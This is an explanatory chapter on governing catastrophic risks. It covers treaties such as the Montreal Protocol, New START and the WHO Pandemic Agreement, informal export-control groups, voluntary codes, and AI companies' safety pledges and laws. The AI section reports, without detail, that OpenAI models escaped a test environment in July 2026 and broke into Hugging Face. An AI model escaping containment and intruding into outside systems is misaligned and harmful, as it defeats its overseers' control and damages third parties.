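The most successful global treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, addressed ozone depletion, a danger that now rarely appears on lists of catastrophic risks. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, and about 25 years later over Antarctica. A simulation led by NASA scientists suggests that if CFC production had instead grown by 3% a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

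In 1985, countries signed a framework convention in Vienna that was binding but so general that it required little of anyone. The Montreal Protocol added precise limits two years later, but these only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out these CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the Protocol, unlike most treaties, lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits for all members on a substance it already covers, with no new round of ratification.

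The Protocol also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers in member countries. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that paid for new equipment. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Protocol.

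Precise limits were useful partly because outsiders could check them. Abbott and colleagues rated the Protocol's original delegation as low. Members later added a review procedure, which still falls short of independent judgment, though Abbott and colleagues thought it had influenced behaviour somewhat. But CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, whereas no comparable instrument can detect a secret pathogen programme from the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

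Some of the success was luck. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell the substitutes. The American government calculated that the benefit of avoiding skin cancers would far exceed the cost even if no other country acted, which put the United States in the position of the large country in the earlier example. Countries have seldom been able to repeat this success. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a commentary in *Nature* in which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that most environmental treaties have been ineffective, with many meetings and little impact, and that countries designed many of them for more manageable problems.

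### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits, which inspectors could no longer verify. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired under its own terms on 5 February 2026.

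President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. Six months later, according to Kommersant's source, there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

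On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply. China has little reason to accept limits soon. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two. A cap at present numbers would legally lock in China's smaller arsenal, while a common ceiling at the American level would let it expand that arsenal about eightfold.

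It is too early to say how much danger the expiry has added. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not yet spoken of directly increasing its number of warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads back onto missiles and to convert some bombers to carry nuclear weapons again. Gatilov was blaming Washington for the lapse when he made these remarks, which Mamrov (2026) reported for Russian state television in *Гатилов*. The two countries have also lost the treaty's exchanges of data, which matters even if neither builds more warheads, because military planners who cannot count the other side's missiles tend to assume the worst.

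### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Countries can also adopt a treaty before it binds any of them. On 20 May 2025, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. But it does not open for signature until the members also adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. They had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. They were still negotiating in November 2026, and the new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

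The annex is a bargain between countries where new diseases may appear and countries whose companies make vaccines. The first group would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside a share of their production for the WHO to distribute in a pandemic. The agreement itself mentions a target of 20%, at least half of it donated. A country that reports an outbreak early helps the whole world but risks travel bans and lost trade, so a guaranteed share of the vaccines would give it more to gain from reporting.

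Governments disagree about how firmly to tie access to pathogen samples and data to the sharing of benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African countries' proposal for what they call a federated model, in which samples and data would stay under the control of countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept a data-access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Some negotiators doubt the value of such controls because companies may be able to get the genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that availability somewhere is different from timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get back. Strict controls could slow vaccine research in the first weeks of an outbreak, but a country that expects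 nothing in return may send its samples late or not at all.

The talks also show why precision is hard to negotiate. At the September session, members were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covered any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports open questions about risk assessment, a list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. Members also had not settled which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, or to whom an advisory group would report. A broad definition would cover more outbreaks, but with a short list each laboratory would know exactly when its duties begin.

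### What 224 studies found

It is easy to choose individual treaties that suit an argument. The largest attempt to avoid this is a 2022 synthesis by a team led by the health lawyer Steven Hoffman. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of these studies were good enough and detailed enough to combine in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results. They covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

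Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, including a reduction in child labour, came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty.

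The team then compared the designs of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, which the team defined as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without enforcement, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. This is probably because a trading partner can retaliate on its own by closing its market, even if the treaty specifies no penalty. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that used trade as a penalty, also fits this explanation.

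The team planned the comparison by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they chose enforcement after seeing the data. But the category became narrower, because the protocol listed "naming and shaming" beside fines and legal penalties, whereas Poirier's description requires a specific sanction or consequence.

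Most surprisingly, the effects were largest when researchers measured from the date countries signed, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. The researchers concluded that successful treaties work mainly through socialization and norms. While governments negotiate, officials get to know one another, campaigners and journalists pay attention, and expectations shift, so most of the change may happen before the treaty becomes law.

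This seems to conflict with the finding on enforcement, because nobody can impose a treaty's penalties before the treaty is in force. Governments may adjust early because they expect penalties later. Or perhaps only governments that already intend to comply will agree to penalties, in which case the enforcement clause reflects their commitment but has little effect of its own. The synthesis cannot distinguish between these explanations, so its evidence for adding sanctions is weaker than its recommendations suggest.

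The pooled figures also need careful interpretation. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size. If a treaty reduces some harm by 2 units and a study's standard error is 1, Z is 2. A study of the same effect with four times as much data would have a standard error of about 0.5 and a Z of about 4, although the treaty did exactly as much good. An average near zero can also mean that the studies were too few or too weak to detect an effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this when they write that many treaties have either not worked or lacked rigorous study.

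### Why high compliance can mislead

Before the synthesis, many lawyers were more optimistic, because states obey most treaties most of the time. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually fall short because of unclear rules and a lack of money or skill, so advice and assistance work better than sanctions. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is a poor measure of success. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Perhaps states comply so readily without any threat of punishment because most treaties are shallow.

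Suppose a treaty requires each of the 25 countries to take a measure cheaper than the detection network, one that costs a country 3 and brings it benefits of 4. All of them comply, but the treaty achieves nothing because each would have taken the measure anyway. Now suppose another treaty requires the full network, which costs 10 and brings the country that builds it 4, and 15 of the 25 comply. Compliance is only 60%, but the 15 networks cost 150 and bring the world benefits of 1,500. Each member also gains 6 by cheating on this deeper treaty, which is why Downs and his colleagues expected deep agreements to need real penalties.

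New START may or may not have restrained the United States and Russia. If neither country wanted to deploy more than 1,550 warheads, the limit did not constrain them and its expiry will change little. If it did restrain them, their deployments should now begin to rise. Russia's promise to respect the limits after it suspended the treaty fits either possibility. So would continued restraint for some years, because each side may hold back as long as the other does. Abbott and colleagues point out that states follow rules for many reasons besides their legal status, including reciprocity and reputation, which makes the separate effect of law hard to identify. The effect of the Montreal Protocol is clearer. Factories all over the world stopped making a profitable product, and many would not have done so without the treaty's trade ban and fund.

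### How far the findings apply to catastrophic risks

The synthesis covers few of the treaties that matter most here. It included only those with more than two members, which excludes New START and the earlier agreements between Washington and Moscow that Rhodes and Kemp consider highly significant for nuclear risk. It could also count only measured outcomes, such as trade flows, child labour or human rights scores. A treaty meant to prevent a disaster that might happen once in a century produces no such data series. Researchers can count destroyed weapons and completed inspections, but they then have to argue that these made a catastrophe less likely.

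A treaty's effect is also hard to measure because countries choose which treaties to join. If peaceful governments are the most willing to give up a weapon, members will behave better than non-members even if the treaty does nothing. The bias can also run the other way. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, which would make a harmless treaty look harmful. Scholars have argued for years about whether a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments changes their behavior. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that the promise constrained governments, and Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that it mostly screened out those that would not have kept it. PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects* describes a later analysis that found both effects.

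This problem is acute for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Almost every country has joined, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, all wanted the bomb. Comparing members with non-members therefore partly compares countries that did not want nuclear weapons with countries that did. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that statistical studies have reached varied results, and examines whether the data can reveal the treaty's effect at all. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence about whether this treaty works.

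Hoffman's broad advice still deserves weight, because governments that want a new treaty should be able to explain why it will do better than most. Hoffman also urged negotiators of the pandemic treaty to include enforcement. The adopted text has no sanctions and gives the WHO no authority to dictate national policy. The annex may be the best substitute for enforcement, if a manufacturer that refuses to share its products loses access to the samples.

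The finding on the size of negotiations is harder to apply. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. This might suit nuclear arms, since three countries own most of the warheads. It suits pathogens badly, because most of the risk could come from a careless laboratory in a country outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. About two dozen countries signed it in September 1987, and the trade ban and the fund later brought in the rest.

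## Non-binding agreements between states and companies

Steven Hoffman's team found that treaties had their largest effects around the time countries signed them, before they had any legal force. If negotiation and publicity produce much of this effect, a non-binding written promise might achieve some of the same results, and sooner. Governments increasingly cooperate without treaties. Between 1990 and 2014, they joined far more new international bodies founded without a treaty than with one. AI companies have since signed promises about catastrophic risks without being legally required to.

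### The growth of informal institutions

In *Informality in Global Governance*, Abbott and Biersteker define informal governance as the rules, norms, structures, procedures and practices that do not appear in the formal rules of treaty-based organisations. They concede that this mostly describes what informality is not, so they also classify it by where it occurs.

Informality *of* an institution means that the body is based on something less than a treaty, such as a memorandum, or has no founding document at all. The G20 group of large economies is one example. Informality *within* an institution refers to the habits by which it works in practice. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, follow unwritten rules that differ substantially from its treaty. Informality *around* an institution refers to the loose groups and networks that form outside its official structure, such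 as the "groups of friends" in which diplomats at the United Nations agree on a common position before a formal meeting.

Abbott and Biersteker compare treaty-based organisations with two kinds of informal body. In informal intergovernmental organisations, states meet regularly to coordinate policy but have no formal secretariat. In public-private initiatives, states work with businesses and campaign groups. Of the three forms, only treaty-based organisations are easy to count.

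| Kind of body | Number in 1990 | Number in 2014 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-based organisations | 313 | About 335 | About 7% |
| Informal intergovernmental organisations | 28 | 82 | 193% |
| Public-private initiatives | 74 | 559 | 655% |

Most of the rapid growth in the last row has little to do with global catastrophic risks. About 55% of the public-private initiatives deal with the environment, 47% with social problems and 46% with development (an initiative can fall under several headings), and few deal with security. By contrast, 60% of the informal intergovernmental organisations, or about 49 bodies, work on security. China, Russia, India and Brazil are among the most frequent members of these organisations but take much less part in public-private initiatives. A body made up only of states is therefore probably better suited to a risk that needs Chinese or Russian cooperation.

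The totals depend on what researchers include. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, cite estimates of more than 200 active informal intergovernmental organisations today. The difference from 82 may come partly from growth since 2014 and partly from wider counting. A count also gives the G20 the same weight as a group that meets once a year and makes no decisions.

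### Why governments avoid treaties

The usual explanation for why states choose informal agreements is that they need no ratification, are easier to negotiate and can be changed easily as circumstances change. The Pandemic Agreement, a formal treaty, is still not open for signature more than a year and a half after its adoption. The Ukraine Defence Contact Group, an informal arrangement through which 57 states and the European Union coordinate military support for Ukraine, began work in April 2022, two months after Russia's invasion.

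Its founders also had to work outside the UN Security Council, where Russia could veto any action. Biedermann and Stephen think such power politics explains the choice of informal organisations better than convenience does. They point out that many informal organisations do not deal with crises, and that many formal ones have emergency procedures. In their account, powerful states see binding commitments as concessions to weaker states in return for support, and prefer informality when they do not need that support. Weaker states also sometimes go outside a formal body if its rules put them at a disadvantage.

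Non-binding agreements give governments more flexibility than treaties but are less reliable. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state its reasons before it withdraws, whereas a member of an informal group can stop doing what it promised at any time. Informal groups also tend to be exclusive. The G7 countries, for example, can agree on a policy among themselves and then press it on a larger organisation whose other members had no part in the discussion.

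Informal agreements also weaken accountability, because parliaments seldom vote on them and the public may never see the terms. As an extreme case, Abbott and Biersteker cite Melissa Carlson and Barbara Koremenos's finding that absolute monarchs cooperate informally with one another to maximise the private benefits they can collect. Elected governments have less scope for this, but confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they kept their commitments.

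### How an export-control group works

The Australia Group has no treaty, but exporters can be taken to court as a result of its decisions. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and it became clear that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from ordinary chemical companies, many of them Western. Several governments restricted such sales, but their lists of restricted goods differed, so when one country refused an order, Iraq's buyers could try another. In June 1985, at Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels to align their controls.

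A country that wants to join must make or trade in the relevant goods, have working export controls with penalties, and get the consent of every existing member. When India joined in 2018, the group reached 42 countries plus the European Union, but China and Russia are not members.

Members agree on lists of goods that need an export licence, including chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. They also agree to require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the buyer may want them for chemical or biological weapons. Each government still decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

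The arrangement depends on a "no undercut" rule. Suppose a government blocks a company's sale of a 6 million euro fermenter because it distrusts the buyer. If a company in a neighboring member country fills the order, the first country loses the sale and the buyer still gets the fermenter. Members therefore tell each other about refusals and promise not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. This weakens the incentive to be the lenient supplier, the same incentive that undermined the network of pathogen detectors.

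The lists gain legal force when governments copy them into their own rules, as the European Union does in its regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and the United States does in its Commerce Control List. A company that ships a listed pathogen without a licence then breaks the law and risks prosecution. If a government approves a reckless sale, however, it breaks only a promise to the other members, who can ask for an explanation but have no inspectors, court or agreed penalty.

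The group's effect is hard to measure because governments keep most refusals confidential, and a determined buyer may turn to a non-member or make the ingredients domestically. Its influence extends beyond its members. China introduced broadly similar controls in 2002, and countries that must set up export controls under Security Council Resolution 1540 can use the group's lists as a model. Some developing countries resent this influence and complain that a club of mostly rich states restricts technology that states promised to share under the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

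Similar informal groups cover nuclear goods, missiles and conventional arms, but informality does not prevent deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus and includes Russia. Since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, members have found it hard to add new items, and several have introduced matching national controls on advanced chip-making and quantum technology outside the arrangement. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite Wassenaar, alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, as an inspiration for worldwide limits on the computing power used to train AI. They argue that such limits would need clear rules, enforcement and independent verification. Wassenaar is the weakest of these models for that purpose because it has no inspectors and leaves enforcement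 to each member.

### Stopping ships without a new law

In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the ship *So San* and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because it could find no legal ground for seizing the cargo. Five months later, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, which Abbott and Biersteker class as an informal intergovernmental organisation.

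A country joins the Proliferation Security Initiative by endorsing a short statement of principles. It promises to stop and search suspected shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials, but only as far as its own law and international law allow. It faces no penalty if it lets a suspicious ship pass. More than 100 countries have endorsed the statement. The initiative has no secretariat or budget, and much of its activity consists of meetings and joint exercises.

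The principles create no new power to board ships, so they would not by themselves have solved the problem of the *So San*. Binding rules have filled part of this gap. The United States negotiated boarding agreements with 11 countries that register many merchant ships, including Panama and Liberia. A 2005 protocol to a treaty on maritime crime also requires states that ratify it to make it an offence, in most circumstances, to transport such weapons by sea.

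Supporters often credit the initiative with the October 2003 interception of the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. Others familiar with the operation have said that it was already under way separately and would have happened anyway. Most interceptions remain secret, so outsiders have few cases from which to judge whether the initiative makes a difference.

### A voluntary code that changed little

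Researchers have evaluated few non-binding agreements directly. One exception is a WHO code on recruiting health workers, which faces an incentive problem similar to that of agreements on catastrophic risk. Rich countries fill vacancies with doctors and nurses from poorer countries that have paid to train them. Each doctor who emigrates costs Kenya an estimated $500,000 in lost investment. In May 2010 the WHO's members adopted the voluntary code, which encourages rich countries not to recruit actively from countries with critical shortages of health workers. A country that complies has to find its staff elsewhere, while most of the benefit goes abroad.

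Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, examined what had changed four years after the code's adoption. They invited 393 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States who recruited health workers, regulated them, made policy on them or studied the subject. Only 44 replied. Of these, 18 were largely unaware of the code, 21 knew of no changes expected from it, and four expected some. Three considered such voluntary codes effective, and most of the others considered them somewhat useful. An earlier survey with the same questions, conducted 11 months after the code's adoption, had similar results.

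Only 11% of the people surveyed responded. People who know about a code are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so awareness among the 349 who did not respond may have been even lower. But the survey measured awareness, and a ministry could have changed its policy without the respondents knowing. Other evidence also gives little sign of success. In 2012 only 37 of 193 countries reported to the WHO that they had taken steps to implement the code. The number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who worked in the United States was still growing by 5.4% a year in 2013, although it might have grown faster without the code.

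An older British code seems to have done better. From 2001, Britain told National Health Service employers not to recruit actively from low-income countries, and a recruitment agency that broke the rules could lose the right to supply the service. International graduates fell from 74.7% of new doctors in the country in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007, though Tam and colleagues caution that much else affected migration in those years. Still, agencies had a good deal to lose, because the health service was Britain's largest employer. Britain needed no treaty because it could use its power as a customer, and governments that buy AI systems have some of the same power.

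### What AI companies promised and did

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the Biden administration to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these pledges as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order followed in October and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed the legislation.

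Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later scored 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores are better evidence of openness than of safety.

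At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China, made a more demanding promise. They agreed to define what level of risk was intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would not develop or deploy it. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline, but some other signatories did not.

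A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Mengesha's main criticism is that the frameworks focus on prevention and hardly cover how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

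Some of the commitments also depend on competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. The company can argue that its restraint would achieve little, since the danger would already exist. Yet if every company reserves this right, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Mengesha proposes that companies file their crisis plans with a public authority's registry, perhaps with a bond they forfeit if they fail to act. Companies have reason to resist this, because fixed triggers limit their managers' freedom when competition is fierce.

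In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had scored highest for keeping the 2023 commitments, so a high score for disclosure did not guarantee careful conduct.

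### How some promises became enforceable

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can change that threshold without the full legislative process. The duties took effect for new models in August 2025.

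The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that does. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Unlike the WHO's recruitment code, this code is backed by a binding law. Meta must still comply with the Act, and from August 2026 the Commission can fine companies that break it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

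California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish frameworks, but in California a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company still decides most of what goes into its framework, and $1 million is trivial for the largest developers. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

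The Hugging Face break-in led at least one company to change its position. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state was already investigating, and in September the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence and was monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law.

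In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. If that accusation succeeds, a public promise about safety could carry legal risk even where no AI law requires the promised precaution. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or promise less.

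### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, an internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to receive the reports.

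Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", and notes that Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that an audit would not stop incidents like the recent break-ins, though he also thought companies could not just ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

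The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January.

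These dates make the accord more precise but no more binding. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies may also hire them a month before the minimum standards exist. Because the accord leaves it to the companies to establish standards, they will have a large say in the tests their own auditors apply.

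| Agreement | What companies promised | What they have done | What authorities can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | To test models and protect their weights | Disclosed about half of what the scorecard looked for | Nothing directly, and the related order ended in January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish frameworks and hold back models with intolerable risks | Mostly published frameworks, some of them late | The duty to publish and follow a framework, in California |
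| EU code of practice, 2025 | To follow detailed steps on safety and security | Mostly signed, though Meta refused | The AI Act's duties, which also bind companies that did not sign |
| White House accord, 2026 | To set up controls, internal teams, audits and board oversight | Agreed on deadlines, all of them still ahead in early December | Nothing directly |

### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

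Pledges can help bring about laws by showing lawmakers what is practical and giving companies a reason to support legislation. Suppose a company already spends $10 million a year on safety tests and its three competitors spend nothing. A law requiring the tests would cost this company nothing extra and remove its competitors' cost advantage. Anthropic, which had already published a framework, endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it, partly because the law would hold competitors to similar standards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, instead welcomes the White House accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

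Critics worry that governments that do not want a law can offer pledges instead. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose while Congress is at an impasse. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors. Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws. If they succeeded and only the accord remained, companies would have fewer legal duties than they have now.

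Neither account neatly fits the order of events. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the first White House pledges, so the process began without them, though it later borrowed from company practice on rules for general-purpose models. In California, the legislature passed a stronger bill than SB 53 in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. The bill would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly on the grounds that it singled out the largest models without regard to how risky their uses were. Leading companies did not promise outside audits until two years after the bill passed the legislature.

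Pledges therefore seem to have influenced the content of laws more than whether governments passed them. European and Californian lawmakers already wanted rules, and the companies' frameworks gave them something to write into law. The federal government did not want rules, and it has not passed a statute after three years of pledges. The break-in at Hugging Face may have done more to change minds than any of the pledges, since OpenAI asked for a stronger law within weeks.

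If lawmakers copy what careful companies already do, the law may be shallow in Downs's sense, with high compliance and little change. SB 53 is open to this criticism. It could still be worthwhile if the main danger comes from a careless company, just as one laboratory accounted for nearly all of the risk in the example of escaping pathogens. Unlike a pledge, a law also covers companies that would never have volunteered.

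However, a law applies only within its jurisdiction. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a non-binding declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. AFP lists the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France among those that did not sign. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, and all five countries can veto action by the UN Security Council.

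The White House accord leaves room for a law, since its text says that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. Its value as preparation for a law depends largely on whether the companies publish the auditors' findings. If they do, legislators will learn which controls work and which companies lack them. If the reports go only to the companies' own boards, a future Congress will have little to build on beyond the page the executives signed in September.

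## Norms against using certain weapons

No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that forbids it to use nuclear weapons in war. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. Governments had built about 125,000 nuclear warheads by 2013, but only two have exploded in war, both in August 1945. Many scholars think an unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons is part of the reason. If they are right, the narrow definition of governance leaves out one of the main protections against nuclear war.

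### How a norm could prevent a strike

Suppose a president is losing a war that a nuclear strike would probably win. The president values victory at 10 and puts the expected harm from the strike, mostly the risk of a wider war, at 7, so the strike seems worthwhile. If the president also expects that violating the norm against nuclear use would damage alliances and reputation, and puts that harm at 5, the total rises to 12 and the strike no longer seems worthwhile. In this case the norm works by adding to the expected harm, so it can restrain even a president who sees nothing wrong with the weapon.

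A stronger norm would take effect before anyone weighed whether to use nuclear weapons. Staff might leave them off the list of options they give the president, because they think using them is wrong or because proposing it would end their careers. Officials also have ideas about what a country like theirs would never do. A norm this strong leaves little evidence in the archives, because people rarely write memos about options that nobody raised.

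In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) describes three effects of norms against using a weapon. Regulative effects constrain behaviour. Constitutive effects change how people classify weapons and what they think a "civilised" state is. Permissive effects draw attention away from the harm that other weapons do. In Vietnam, for example, the United States dropped conventional bombs with the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

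### The life cycle of a norm

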